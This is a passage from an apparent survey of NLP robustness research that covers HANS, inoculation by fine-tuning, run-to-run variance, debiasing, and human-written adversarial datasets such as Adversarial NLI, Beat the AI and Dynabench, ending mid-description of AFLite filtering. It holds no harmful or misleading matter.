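McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a template dataset, to catch three shortcuts that models may use in NLI. The first is to predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, as in the judge and actor example. The second is to predict it whenever the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The third is to predict it whenever the hypothesis is a complete clause within the premise, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". Each shortcut has five templates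 where it gives the right label and five where it doesn't, with 1,000 pairs per template. The only labels are entailment and non-entailment.

BERT scored 95% to 99% where the shortcuts work and 4% to 16% where they fail. The researchers then retrained it on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the same 30 templates, about 8% more data. Its score rose to 100% in every category, and its MultiNLI score stayed about the same (84.4%, against 84.1% without the new pairs). ESIM did almost exactly as well.

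After retraining, the decomposable attention model reached only 26% on the non-entailed word-overlap pairs and lost 6.4 points on MultiNLI. It ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "The actor paid the judge" from "The judge paid the actor". Retraining can therefore identify a limit of a model if the labels depend on something the model can't represent and the way the examples are constructed offers no other clue.

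Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, were more interested in repairing models than in diagnosing them. They wrote rules that generate eight datasets, or "fragments". Six cover elementary logic, such as negation, counting and comparisons of height, and the other two cover monotonicity, which determines whether a sentence still follows when a word is replaced with a more general or more specific one. "All dogs danced" entails "All poodles danced", but not "All mammals danced".

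They also changed how inoculation picks the model to report. Liu, Schwartz and Smith had taken the run with the best challenge score. Richardson and colleagues trained several versions M for each sample size and took the one with the highest average:

M* = the M that maximises (S_challenge(M) + S_original(M)) / 2

Suppose one run scores 90 on the challenge data and 82 on the original, and another scores 93 and 76. The averages are 86 and 84.5, so this rule chooses the first run, while the older rule chooses the second. The researchers call the procedure "lossless inoculation", although it only balances the loss on the original data against the gain on the challenge data and sets no limit on either.

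| Accuracy (%) after inoculation | Six logic fragments | Two monotonicity fragments | Change on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.0 | 97.8 | −1.3 |
| ESIM | 86.4 | 96.5 | −5.9 |
| Decomposable attention | 71.7 | 93.5 | −6.7 |

BERT had scored 47.3% on the logic fragments and 62.8% on monotonicity beforehand. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) uses the same selection rule on a dataset about negation.

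Averaging is sensible for someone who wants a model that does both tasks. It is less suitable for diagnosis, because a rule that favours small drops in performance tends to select versions of the model in which a shortcut doesn't affect results on the original data.

The names of people and places in the logic test sets did not occur in training, so BERT had not memorised names, but the templates were the same. Richardson and colleagues checked for artefacts by training a simple model on the hypotheses alone. They treated its poor results as a sign that the fragments are not trivial, but it scored 49.3% on logic and 56.7% on monotonicity, where always giving the most common label scores about 34%. A good part of the labels must therefore be predictable from the hypotheses alone. They also tested models trained only on a monotonicity fragment on examples with entirely new nouns and verbs,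 and BERT still did well. They left open how far models trained on fragments can generalise beyond them.

### Cases withheld from training

To find out whether BERT had only memorised the HANS templates, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments, each leaving six of the 30 templates out of training and using them for testing. The results for BERT were mixed, as six of them show.

| Premise and hypothesis | Correct label | Accuracy (%) before | Accuracy (%) after, with this template withheld |
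|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably the artists saw the authors" / "The artists saw the authors" | Non-entailment | 8 | 84 |
| "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" / "The lawyers advised the manager" | Entailment | 100 | 96 |
| "Unless the senators ran, …" / "The senators ran" | Non-entailment | 50 | 100 |
| "Because the banker ran, …" / "The banker ran" | Entailment | 100 | 3 |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | Non-entailment | 0 | 0 |
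| "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors" | Entailment | 100 | 0 |

BERT succeeded in the first two rows, even though it had no HANS examples with such adverbs in training. It learned from the other templates to stop accepting every clause in the premise as entailed, while still treating "certainly" differently from "probably".

In the next two rows, the model got "unless" entirely right and "because" almost entirely wrong, which means that it labelled nearly all these pairs as non-entailment. Anyone who looked only at the pairs where the old shortcut fails would have seen a perfect score.

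The passives are the clearest case of a new shortcut. In one experiment, the researchers withheld the entailed passives from the training data but kept the non-entailed ones, and BERT called every passive a non-entailment. In another, they withheld the non-entailed passives instead, and BERT called every passive an entailment. In both cases, BERT seems to have learned which label went with a passive premise and ignored who did what to whom.

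BERT's average accuracy across all 30 withheld templates rose from 12% to 56% on non-entailed pairs but fell from 98% to 73% on entailed pairs. Its overall average rose from 55% to 64%, about a fifth of the improvement it showed when the templates were part of the training data and its accuracy reached 100%.

McCoy and colleagues also used a test built by other researchers, whose sentences compare two things, as in "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", with the two nouns swapped in the hypothesis. HANS contains no comparatives and uses a different vocabulary. On short non-entailed pairs, training with HANS examples raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73%. On long ones it rose only from 26% to 33%, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short. Accuracy on the entailed pairs remained at 100%, so BERT had not simply started to answer "non-entailment" more often. The result on short comparatives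 is the best evidence from these years that training on a challenge dataset can teach a model something beyond how the dataset was built. In reading comprehension, Wang and Bansal's AddSentDiverse had shown a similar benefit from varied training data, but only for distractors of one general type.

### When a model could have known the answer

A model that fails on a withheld case may have had no way to work out the right answer from its training data. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) argued that we can't conclude anything about the model from such a failure, and proposed a formal test of whether the training data are sufficient to work out the answer.

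This approach breaks a problem into steps, each a small function with a limited number of possible inputs. A training set is fair if it covers every input that each function can receive. The definition relies on a simple learner that is given the order of the steps and memorises the result of each one. If this learner gets every answer right after training, the data were sufficient.

Their smallest example has eight sentences of the form "if A then B", where B is either "not X" or "keep X" (which leaves X unchanged). T stands for true and F for false. Four sentences are enough for training:

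| Training sentence | Inner step learned | Outer step learned |
|---|---|---|
| If T then keep F | keep F = F | if T then F = F |
| If T then not F | not F = T | if T then T = T |
| If F then not T | not T = F | if F then F = T |
| If F then keep T | keep T = T | if F then T = T |

The sentence "If T then not T" is new to the learner, but the rows it was given contain every step needed to evaluate it. The third row gives "not T = F", and the first gives "if T then F = F", so the sentence is false. Without the third row, the learner would have had no way to work out what "not T" means, and a wrong answer would not have shown a flaw in the learner.

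Geiger and colleagues built a much harder version with NLI pairs that combine "every", "some", "no", "not every" and "does not" with artificial words. They trained six models on 500,000 pairs, along with the correct answers to the intermediate steps. Four standard types of model scored between 47% and 54% on new pairs. One of these, a recurrent network, scored 98% on its training data but 53% on the new pairs. Two models that combine the premise and hypothesis step by step, along the same tree that the simple learner uses, scored 80% and 90%. The researchers concluded that the standard models' architecture was the problem.

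Their definition of fairness tends to favor those two models, though. The data are sufficient for a learner that already knows how the problem divides into steps. A network without that knowledge has to discover the division from examples that may also fit other divisions. The experiment shows fairly well that the standard models don't find the right division by themselves, even when given the intermediate answers.

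By Geiger and colleagues' standard, the earlier retraining experiments are unfair tests. Naik and colleagues retrained on a single tautology, which didn't train the model to ignore a different one. If a model treats numbers as separate symbols, training on 30 to 49 gives it no information about whether 62 is less than 75. These tests therefore can't prove that a model is incapable of the skill. They do show that it doesn't have the skill yet, which is enough to discredit a recovered score as evidence of the skill. Concluding that a model cannot learn something, as Outcome 2 does, also requires a fair test.

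### Variation between training runs

All these comparisons assume that a model would score about the same if retrained. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the random starting values of the output layer and the random order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

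*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how later researchers divided these models into two groups by their scores on the word-overlap part of HANS. The higher-scoring group used syntax, while the other treated sentences more or less as unordered sets of words. The two groups lay in separate low-error regions of the space of network weights. Models in both regions fit MultiNLI about equally well, so the training data did not determine which kind of model a given run would produce.

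Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, found the same problem in other challenge datasets. They trained each of several models ten times. MultiNLI scores hardly varied, but the best and worst runs were ten points apart on the numerical stress test and four points apart on HANS as a whole. Corrected for dataset size, the standard deviation on the numerical test was up to 27 times that on MultiNLI. The effect was much smaller for Adversarial SQuAD, where BERT's standard deviation on AddSent was 2.6 times that on ordinary SQuAD.

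Their explanation is that examples in these sets are too alike. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. The accuracy on N examples is the average of the Cᵢ, and its variance between runs is

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) × [Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)]

The first sum comes from the randomness of single answers, and the second from answers that change together. If half of all runs get each of 1,000 examples right and the answers are independent, the standard deviation of the accuracy is 50/√1000, or 1.6 points. If the examples instead fall into ten independent groups of 100, and a run gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong, the standard deviation is 50/√10, or 15.8 points, the same as for a test of only ten independent examples. Zhou and colleagues estimated both sums from repeated runs and found that the second contributed much more to the variance.

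Small changes in a single run therefore mean little. The HANS paper gives one accuracy for each withheld template and doesn't report how much it varies between runs. The largest gains are probably real. When the researchers withheld the subject and object swaps, BERT's accuracy on them rose from 0% to 100%, well outside the range of the 100 ordinary runs. The rise from 1% to 44% on withheld sentences with "or" is harder to trust.

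### Gains on one test set and losses on others

A model can also get better at a challenge dataset without training on any of its examples. Debiasing methods change how the model learns from the original data. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) compared several of these methods on ten adversarial datasets.

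The methods start with a second model that is given only the suspected shortcut, such as how many words the two sentences share. One method multiplies the weight of each training example by 1 − b, where b is the probability that the second model gives to the correct label. A pair that this model gets right with 90% confidence therefore counts a tenth as much. Another method combines the two models' predictions during training, which leaves the main model to learn what the shortcut doesn't explain.

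| Accuracy (%) of BERT | No debiasing | Against word overlap (combined predictions) | Against hypothesis-only cues (reweighted) | Against sentence length (reweighted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 56.9 |
| MultiNLI pairs with misleading surface patterns | 73.9 | 70.1 | 74.7 | 75.2 |
| Length mismatch | 82.2 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| MultiNLI | 83.5 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

Each method improved the score on the test for its own shortcut. The method against word overlap made BERT do worse on misleading surface patterns, and the method against sentence length lowered the HANS score by 6.9 points. The 7.2-point gain on HANS is larger than the variation between runs that Zhou and colleagues found, but many of the other differences are too small to interpret.

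These models had seen no HANS examples, so their HANS result is more convincing than a recovery through fine-tuning on the same templates. But the result is not fully independent of the test. The word-overlap model receives as inputs whether all words of the hypothesis occur in the premise and whether they occur there in the same order. These inputs are close to the definitions that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen used to build HANS, and a researcher who knows how a test works can adapt a model to it without using any of its examples.

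Liu, Zheng and colleagues also doubled the training data with altered copies. Copies with premise and hypothesis swapped raised the score from 82.6% to 86.8% on a test made of MultiNLI pairs swapped in the same way. This was the largest gain from any kind of copy, but the same copies left HANS at about its old level (63.5%). Copies with paraphrased hypotheses matched the tests less obviously and brought smaller gains, including 2.7 points on HANS.

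The broadest improvement came from combining four NLI datasets with different origins, for a total of 1.35 million pairs. RoBERTa's average over the adversarial tests rose from 77.8% with MultiNLI alone to 80.7%, and its average over four general NLI tests rose from 62.0% to 63.4%. Part of the adversarial gain again reflects a shared source, because one of the adversarial tests consists of difficult pairs from the SNLI test set. Adding SNLI alone to the training data raised the score on that test from 76.6% to 82.8%. The score on HANS, which shares no templates with the four datasets, rose from 72.0% to 77.0%.

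Adding SNLI and a set of examples adapted from other language tasks had already raised the HANS score to 75.1%. The fourth dataset, Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to fool a model, added the last 1.9 points. It also accounted for about half of the gain in the average score across all the adversarial tests. That average was 79.3% without it.

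## 2020–2022: Training on adversarial examples written by people

Challenge examples generated by a program, such as those in AddSent and the negation test, repeat patterns that a model can learn. Around 2019, several teams began to have people write the examples instead. In adversarial data collection, workers write examples while a model answers them, and they earn a bonus for each one it gets wrong. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) explain in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* that automatic methods concentrate on one aspect of language, such as paraphrase or syntax, while people can vary anything they think of. Many writers should therefore leave fewer artefacts than one template. If a model picks up a shortcut, the bonus gives writers a reason to find it, and the next batch of training data should contain examples where the shortcut fails.

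### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a short passage as the premise and a target label. The writer typed a hypothesis and saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If the model was wrong, two other workers checked the label, and a third settled disagreements. For example, one passage contrasts melee weapons, used hand to hand, with ranged weapons. The model labelled "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" as entailment, although it contradicts the passage.

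After each round, the researchers added the new data to the training set, trained a stronger model and started again with new passages. The writers tried to cause errors in BERT in the first round and in a group of RoBERTa models in the second and third. The 162,865 training pairs include many that the model got right, but the test sets contain only confirmed errors. Writers produced a confirmed error in 18% of attempts in the first round and in 8% to 9% in the other two.

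The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy with and without the new data. The "all" rows also include FEVER, a fact-checking dataset converted to NLI, which made little difference to accuracy on the later rounds. The last two rows are for models that were given only the hypothesis.

| Accuracy (%) of RoBERTa, by training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
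| SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| All, with Adversarial NLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
| SNLI and MultiNLI, hypothesis only | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| All, hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 | 60.2 |

RoBERTa gained 22 to 26 points on the adversarial test sets and lost nothing on the ordinary ones. The ordinary scores still didn't fall when the researchers replaced part of SNLI and MultiNLI with the same number of adversarial pairs, so the result was not simply due to more data.

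The hypothesis-only results are less encouraging. In rounds 2 and 3, the full model beat the hypothesis-only model, which doesn't see the premise, by only 2.6 and 1.6 points. Nie and colleagues conclude that the test sets are too hard for current models to do better than guessing from the hypothesis. They rule out bad training data because RoBERTa trained only on Adversarial NLI scores about 86% on MultiNLI. But the hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored no better than chance on the new test sets, and training on the new data raised its score well above chance. The writers had therefore introduced artefacts that differed from those in SNLI and MultiNLI. The full model may not have relied on them, but in rounds 2 and 3 it scored barely higher than a model could by using them alone.

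The researchers also kept some writers' examples out of the training data, to see whether models learn the habits of particular people. Before training on Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa (trained with FEVER) scored 33.7% on these writers' examples and 32.8% on the whole test set. Afterwards it scored 49.7% and 53.7%. It gained 16.0 points on the unfamiliar writers and 20.9 overall, so roughly a quarter of the improvement did not carry over to new people. This is a moderate difference, though the researchers call it negligible.

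### "Beat the AI" and stronger opponents

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) ran a similar loop for reading comprehension. A worker wrote a question about a Wikipedia passage and highlighted the answer, and then the model answered. The researchers kept the question only if the F1 score between the two answers was 40% or lower. Otherwise, the worker had to try again. They repeated the process with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, each trained on SQuAD, and collected 10,000 training questions with each model.

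For comparison, they took 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions on the same passages. The scores are averages over ten training runs. The last column is for Natural Questions, a dataset whose creators collected the questions before finding passages to answer them.

| F1 of RoBERTa, by training questions | SQuAD | Beat BiDAF | Beat BERT | Beat RoBERTa | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
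| Beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Beat BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 |

Training on any of the three adversarial sets improved scores on all three. On test questions that had beaten RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 41.0 after training on questions from the same set, and almost as high, 39.9, after training on questions that had beaten BiDAF, a far weaker model. But adversarial training also lowered the score on ordinary SQuAD, by up to 10.7 points, and the drop was larger when the training questions had beaten a stronger model.

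That loss disappeared when the researchers added the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set. RoBERTa then scored 86.5 on SQuAD, against 86.3 without them, and its score on the questions that beat RoBERTa rose from 26.7 to 45.9. By Liu, Schwartz and Smith's measure, this closes 19.2 / 59.6, or 32%, of the performance gap without lowering the original score, which puts the result between Outcomes 1 and 2. Complete recovery would be too much to expect, because people scored only 73.7 on these questions.

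Some of the original failures were specific to one training run. The RoBERTa model that the workers tried to fool scored 5.9 on the test questions, which were designed to defeat it. Copies trained on the same data with different random starting values averaged 26.7. A researcher who measured improvement from 5.9 would therefore attribute to adversarial training about 21 points that come from retraining on the same data.

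BiDAF didn't learn from the new data in the same way. After training on 10,000 questions it had answered incorrectly, it scored 11.6 on further questions of that kind, compared with 15.7 after training on ordinary questions. Its SQuAD score fell from 54.3 to 20.9. Bartolo and colleagues attribute this to a limitation of the model, which is plausible because BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same questions.

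### A randomised comparison

The adversarial and ordinary questions in these experiments came from different workers, with different instructions and pay, and any of these differences could have affected the results. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed this problem in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning workers to three groups. The first group tried to fool BERT, the second tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model present.

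All three groups worked on the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage for $0.75. Workers in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong, so they could double their pay. The study involved 984 workers, took seven months and cost about $50,000. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions.

The researchers then built three training sets for each opponent. If two of the five adversarial questions on a passage fooled BERT, for example, the "fooled" set takes those two. The "random" set takes any two of the five, whether or not they fooled BERT. The "standard" set takes any two of the five questions that the third group wrote for that passage. The three sets therefore have the same number of questions per passage. Each set has about 11,300 training questions when the opponent is BERT and 14,600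 when it is ELECTRA. The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set.

The next table gives RoBERTa's results with the sets built around BERT. The first three rows cover the adversarial datasets from "Beat the AI". The other rows cover the twelve datasets of MRQA, a 2019 competition that tested whether reading models generalise to new data. The averages are calculated from the individual scores.

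| Exact match of RoBERTa, by training set | Standard | Random | Fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| Beat BERT | 20.0 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
| Beat BiDAF | 40.0 | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| **Average of the three** | **24.3** | **33.5** | **32.8** |
| BioASQ | 41.3 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DROP | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| DuoRC | 41.1 | 36.7 | 31.4 |
| Relation Extraction | 72.6 | 71.0 | 67.0 |
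| RACE | 29.5 | 31.6 | 28.2 |
| TextbookQA | 35.6 | 29.8 | 25.4 |
| HotpotQA | 52.0 | 50.7 | 46.5 |
| Natural Questions | 47.9 | 48.1 | 41.6 |
| NewsQA | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| SearchQA | 24.9 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| TriviaQA | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| **Average of the twelve** | **43.9** | **42.6** | **38.0** |

Kaushik and colleagues report that models trained on questions that fooled an opponent scored 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 points higher on the three adversarial sets than models trained on standard questions. These figures match the rows of their table for models that also trained on the original 23,100 questions used to train the opponents. Without the original questions, the differences are 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3 points.

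On eleven of the twelve MRQA datasets, RoBERTa scored lower when trained on questions that had fooled a model than when trained on standard questions. The average drop across all twelve was 5.9 points. The exception was DROP, whose creators had also required writers to produce questions that a model answered wrongly.

Adversarial data worked best with RoBERTa. Compared with training on standard questions, training BERT on questions that had fooled a model lowered its scores on all twelve MRQA datasets. On the adversarial test sets, BERT gained at most two points, and it lost five on the set of questions that had fooled BiDAF. RoBERTa trained on questions that had fooled ELECTRA gained four to six points on the adversarial sets and lost an average of about two on MRQA.

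Adding the original questions didn't solve the problem. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on MRQA after training on the original questions alone. Adding standard questions raised the average to 47.7, while adding questions that had fooled a model lowered it to 42.2. On the original development set, however, RoBERTa scored almost the same with either mixture (73.0 and 72.6). As in "Beat the AI", mixing in original data protected the score on the original test, but that score didn't reflect the losses elsewhere.

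### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

In adversarial collection, writers who want to fool a model write different questions than they otherwise would, and the researchers then keep only the ones the model got wrong. The random set separates these effects, because its questions differ from the standard ones only in what the writers were trying to do and from the fooled ones only in how they were selected.

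| Change in RoBERTa's average exact match | Three adversarial sets | Twelve MRQA sets |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of writers' intent (standard to random) | +9.3 | −1.3 |
| Effect of selection (random to fooled) | −0.7 | −4.6 |

All of the gain came from having people try to fool the model, and most of the loss came from keeping only the questions that succeeded. Models trained on those questions scored lower on every MRQA dataset than models trained on randomly chosen ones. Keeping only the questions a model gets wrong is the usual practice because they seem the most instructive, but here it made the data less useful. Kaushik and colleagues also conclude that the process of trying to fool the model may matter more than whether a question does.

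Wrong answers in the data may be part of the reason. If a worker highlights the wrong answer, a correct model appears to fail. The questions that fooled BERT, including those for testing, number 13,590 out of about 50,000. Suppose 5% of the 50,000, or 2,500, had a wrong answer, and BERT disagreed with nearly all of those answers. These questions would make up about 18% of the fooled set and a much smaller share of the random one. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions in this study. Adversarial NLI suggests how large the problem can be. Its models disagreed with the writer's label on 18.5% of hypotheses, and checkers confirmed a model error in only about half of these cases.

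Selection also changes the mix of question types. Each BERT set had 1,130 development questions, of which 148 began with "when" in the standard set, 103 in the random set and 50 in the fooled set. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers learned to avoid asking for them, and selection removed many of the date questions that remained. A model trained on the fooled set therefore gets little practice with a common kind of question.

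Wrong answers and missing question types are better explanations than a third possibility, that the model learns to distrust the most obvious answer. In the fooled set, the answer BERT would give is always wrong, so avoiding it always helps. But a model that had learned to avoid the obvious answer should do better on other adversarial sets than one trained on random questions, and RoBERTa did not.

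### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Wallace and colleagues suspected that adversarial data needed more than one round of collection to show its value. They collected NLI hypotheses for 20 rounds, using only ten paragraphs so that a model could improve quickly. The task had two labels, entailed and not entailed. One group of workers tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round, another tried to fool the initial model throughout, and a third wrote without a model. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, and at least three other workers labelled each hypothesis.

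Eight researchers wrote the main test, about 1,000 new hypotheses on the same ten paragraphs, without using a model. For the first four rounds, the standard data gave the best results. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the retrained opponent scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. The model trained on data from the fixed opponent scored between these two. People scored 93.2%.

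This is the best evidence for adversarial training data, because the test examples were not chosen for fooling a model. The advantage was smaller but still present when the researchers trained ALBERT, a different pre-trained model, which scored 85.8% with adversarial training data and 83.1% with standard data. The adversarial hypotheses also contained fewer artefacts. A model that was given only the hypothesis scored 69.7% on them and 75.4% on the standard ones.

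The test may still favour adversarial data a little. Three of the study's authors wrote 680 of the examples, and the writers loosely followed a list of inference types from *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020). That list was drawn up to classify the errors in Adversarial NLI, so a test organised around it probably contains more of what adversarial writers look for than ordinary text does.

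Several differences in design could reconcile these results with the randomised study:

- Wallace's team kept every hypothesis that passed the label check, whether or not it fooled the model. Their data therefore resemble the random set more than the fooled one, and the random set did much less harm.
- They checked every label and discarded 37% of the hypotheses written against the retrained model, so wrong answers were less of a problem.
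- They had about 700 training examples for each paragraph, while the fooled set for BERT had about three per passage. Their own first four rounds, with far fewer examples, also favoured standard data.
- They tested on the paragraphs used in training, while the MRQA datasets have other texts and other kinds of question.

The last difference probably matters most. Twenty rounds made Wallace and colleagues' model more accurate on those ten paragraphs. On HANS and mismatched MultiNLI, however, all three kinds of training data gave about the same accuracy, and none improved on the initial model. The researchers hope that repeating the process with many more paragraphs would improve models more generally, but they did not test this.

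### A skill or a style of question

RoBERTa improved by about nine points on other adversarial sets, whose questions different workers had written against different models. A shared style may explain this gain. The "Beat the AI" interface told workers to avoid words from the passage. The longest run of words shared by question and passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the questions that beat RoBERTa. In samples of 100, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions but only 8% of those that beat BiDAF.

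Handling paraphrase is a real skill that should help models answer questions from people who never saw the passage, but the evidence that adversarial training teaches it is mixed. In "Beat the AI", training on questions that beat BiDAF raised RoBERTa's F1 on Natural Questions from 62.8 to 66.9, which suggests that the training helped with paraphrase. Training on questions that beat RoBERTa lowered F1 slightly, to 61.6. In the randomised study, the random set gave no advantage over the standard set on Natural Questions. If adversarial writing taught a broad ability to handle paraphrase, the benefit should not depend so much on which model the writers faced.

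The result on DROP is similarly ambiguous. DROP's writers had to write questions that BiDAF answered incorrectly, so the dataset may share the adversarial style. It also contains many comparisons, and adversarial writers in the randomised study used more numbers than the standard group. Of 100 questions from each set, 11 in the fooled set and 18 in the random set required numerical reasoning, compared with 7 in the standard set. The 14-point gain from the random set could come from practice with numbers, the shared style, or both. Kaushik's team suggest having workers edit existing questions instead of writing new ones, which would keep the mix of questions closer to the original.

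The NLI stress tests are useful here because a program built them, so they can't share the writers' style. Nie and colleagues tested RoBERTa on them with and without Adversarial NLI in its training data. Adding it raised accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, a larger difference than the ten-point spread that Zhou and colleagues found between training runs. The model had not trained on that test's templates, so it can't have learned its phrase rules from them. This is fairly good evidence that a skill carried over. Writers looking for a bonus had good reason to try dates and ages, and they used numbers in about a third of the examples in the first two rounds. Accuracy on matched pairs hardly changed on the negation test (61.9% to 62.2%) or on word overlap (67.9% to 67.4%), although the researchers list both among the tests where the new data helped most. Few writers would think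 of ending a sentence with "and false is not true", as the negation test does.

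## 2020–2022: The dispute over adversarial datasets as benchmarks

Adversarial NLI and "Beat the AI" produced test sets as well as training data, and by 2021 researchers disagreed about what those test sets measured, though they agreed that ordinary benchmarks had stopped working. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) point to GLUE, a collection of language tasks that was saturated within a year, although its creators had thought it beyond the methods of 2018. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) add that the organisers of GLUE's successor had to exclude most of the proposed tasks because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers on them.

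### Tests that move with the models

Kiela and colleagues proposed replacing fixed benchmarks with an endless series of rounds of data collection. Their website, Dynabench, collects examples as Adversarial NLI did. Each round's examples are used to test models and to train the model that writers try to fool in the next round. The researchers chose adversarial writing because they care more about a model's worst-case performance than its average performance, especially in critical systems.

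The platform's measure is the validated model error rate, the number of confirmed model errors divided by the number of examples. It was 33% for NLI, 34% for question answering, 35% for sentiment and 44% for hate speech, which the researchers took as proof that none of these tasks was solved. The rate depends on what counts as an example. Nearly all of the 170,294 NLI examples come from the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, where writers produced a confirmed error in at most 18% of attempts, so the 33% must leave out many failed attempts. The rate also depends on who writes the examples. Kiela and colleagues expect linguists to fool models far more often than crowdworkers do.

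"Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP" answers several objections to its approach. The people writing examples might concentrate on one weakness while models forget how to handle an earlier one, so it recommends also testing on all past rounds and on good static test sets. The examples might reflect the quirks of the model they were written against, so the fourth NLI round uses two models of different types. It calls the objection that the method can't account for future models "very valid", and can only assume that a combination of today's models is a good enough substitute for them. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 with checking, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, but a test that stays hard for longer may be worth the extra money.

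### Why a model's errors may make a poor test

Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting examples that current models get wrong is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Any model that makes mistakes will fail a test made up entirely of its own mistakes. Such a test also gives researchers a reason to build models that differ from the original but are no better.

Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a third answers 800 correctly, with all three making their errors independently. If a researcher keeps only the 100 questions that the first model got wrong, the first scores 0%, the second about 90% and the third about 80%. The third model then ranks far above the first, despite being less accurate on the full set. Real models share many of their errors, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. Selection can also remove almost all the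 questions that test a particular skill, much as it reduced the number of "when" questions in the randomised study. A later model that lacks that skill then scores almost as well as it would with it.

Bowman and Dahl want benchmarks to meet four criteria instead. The first is validity, meaning that a clearly higher score should be strong evidence of a better model. At a minimum, the test has to cover the full range of language in its domain and plausibly test every behaviour the task requires. It also has to be free enough of artefacts that no system can score close to humans without those behaviours.

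A test built by one fixed rule does badly on Bowman and Dahl's criteria for a valid benchmark, partly because it covers too little variation. The negation test adds the same five words to every hypothesis, and three rules about two phrases are enough to reach 82% accuracy on the numerical test. Bowman and Dahl also expect a gain on a valid benchmark to carry over to any other valid test of the same task and domain, but BiDAF's gain on AddSent mostly disappeared when the distractor moved to the start of the paragraph.

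The second criterion, reliable annotation, is easier for a fixed rule to meet, because logic or arithmetic can be used to work out how the change affects the label. Bad labels in the original data still carry over, and some rules are less safe than others, as the antonym substitutions showed. The third criterion is statistical power, the ability to detect a real difference between two models. A program can generate thousands of examples with almost no effort, but similar examples add less information than the same number of varied ones, as Zhou and colleagues' repeated training runs had shown.

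The last criterion is that a benchmark should not reward harmful social biases. Adding a tautology to MultiNLI has no effect on this. Bowman and Dahl suggest separate expert-written tests for particular biases, reported next to the main score. They similarly accept the NLI stress tests as a way to diagnose specific failures, but object to using such tests as the measure of progress on a whole task.

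They estimate that an NLI test of the kind they propose, with 500,000 examples and ten labels per example, would cost over $1 million on optimistic assumptions. They also have no simple check for validity, so a research team could meet the other three criteria and still not know whether its benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

### Filtering test sets with 18 models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much the choice of opponent matters. They adapted AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy examples from a dataset:

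1. Fine-tune a pre-trained model on a small part of the training data and use it to turn every example into a list of numbers.
2. Train many weak classifiers on random subsets of these lists.
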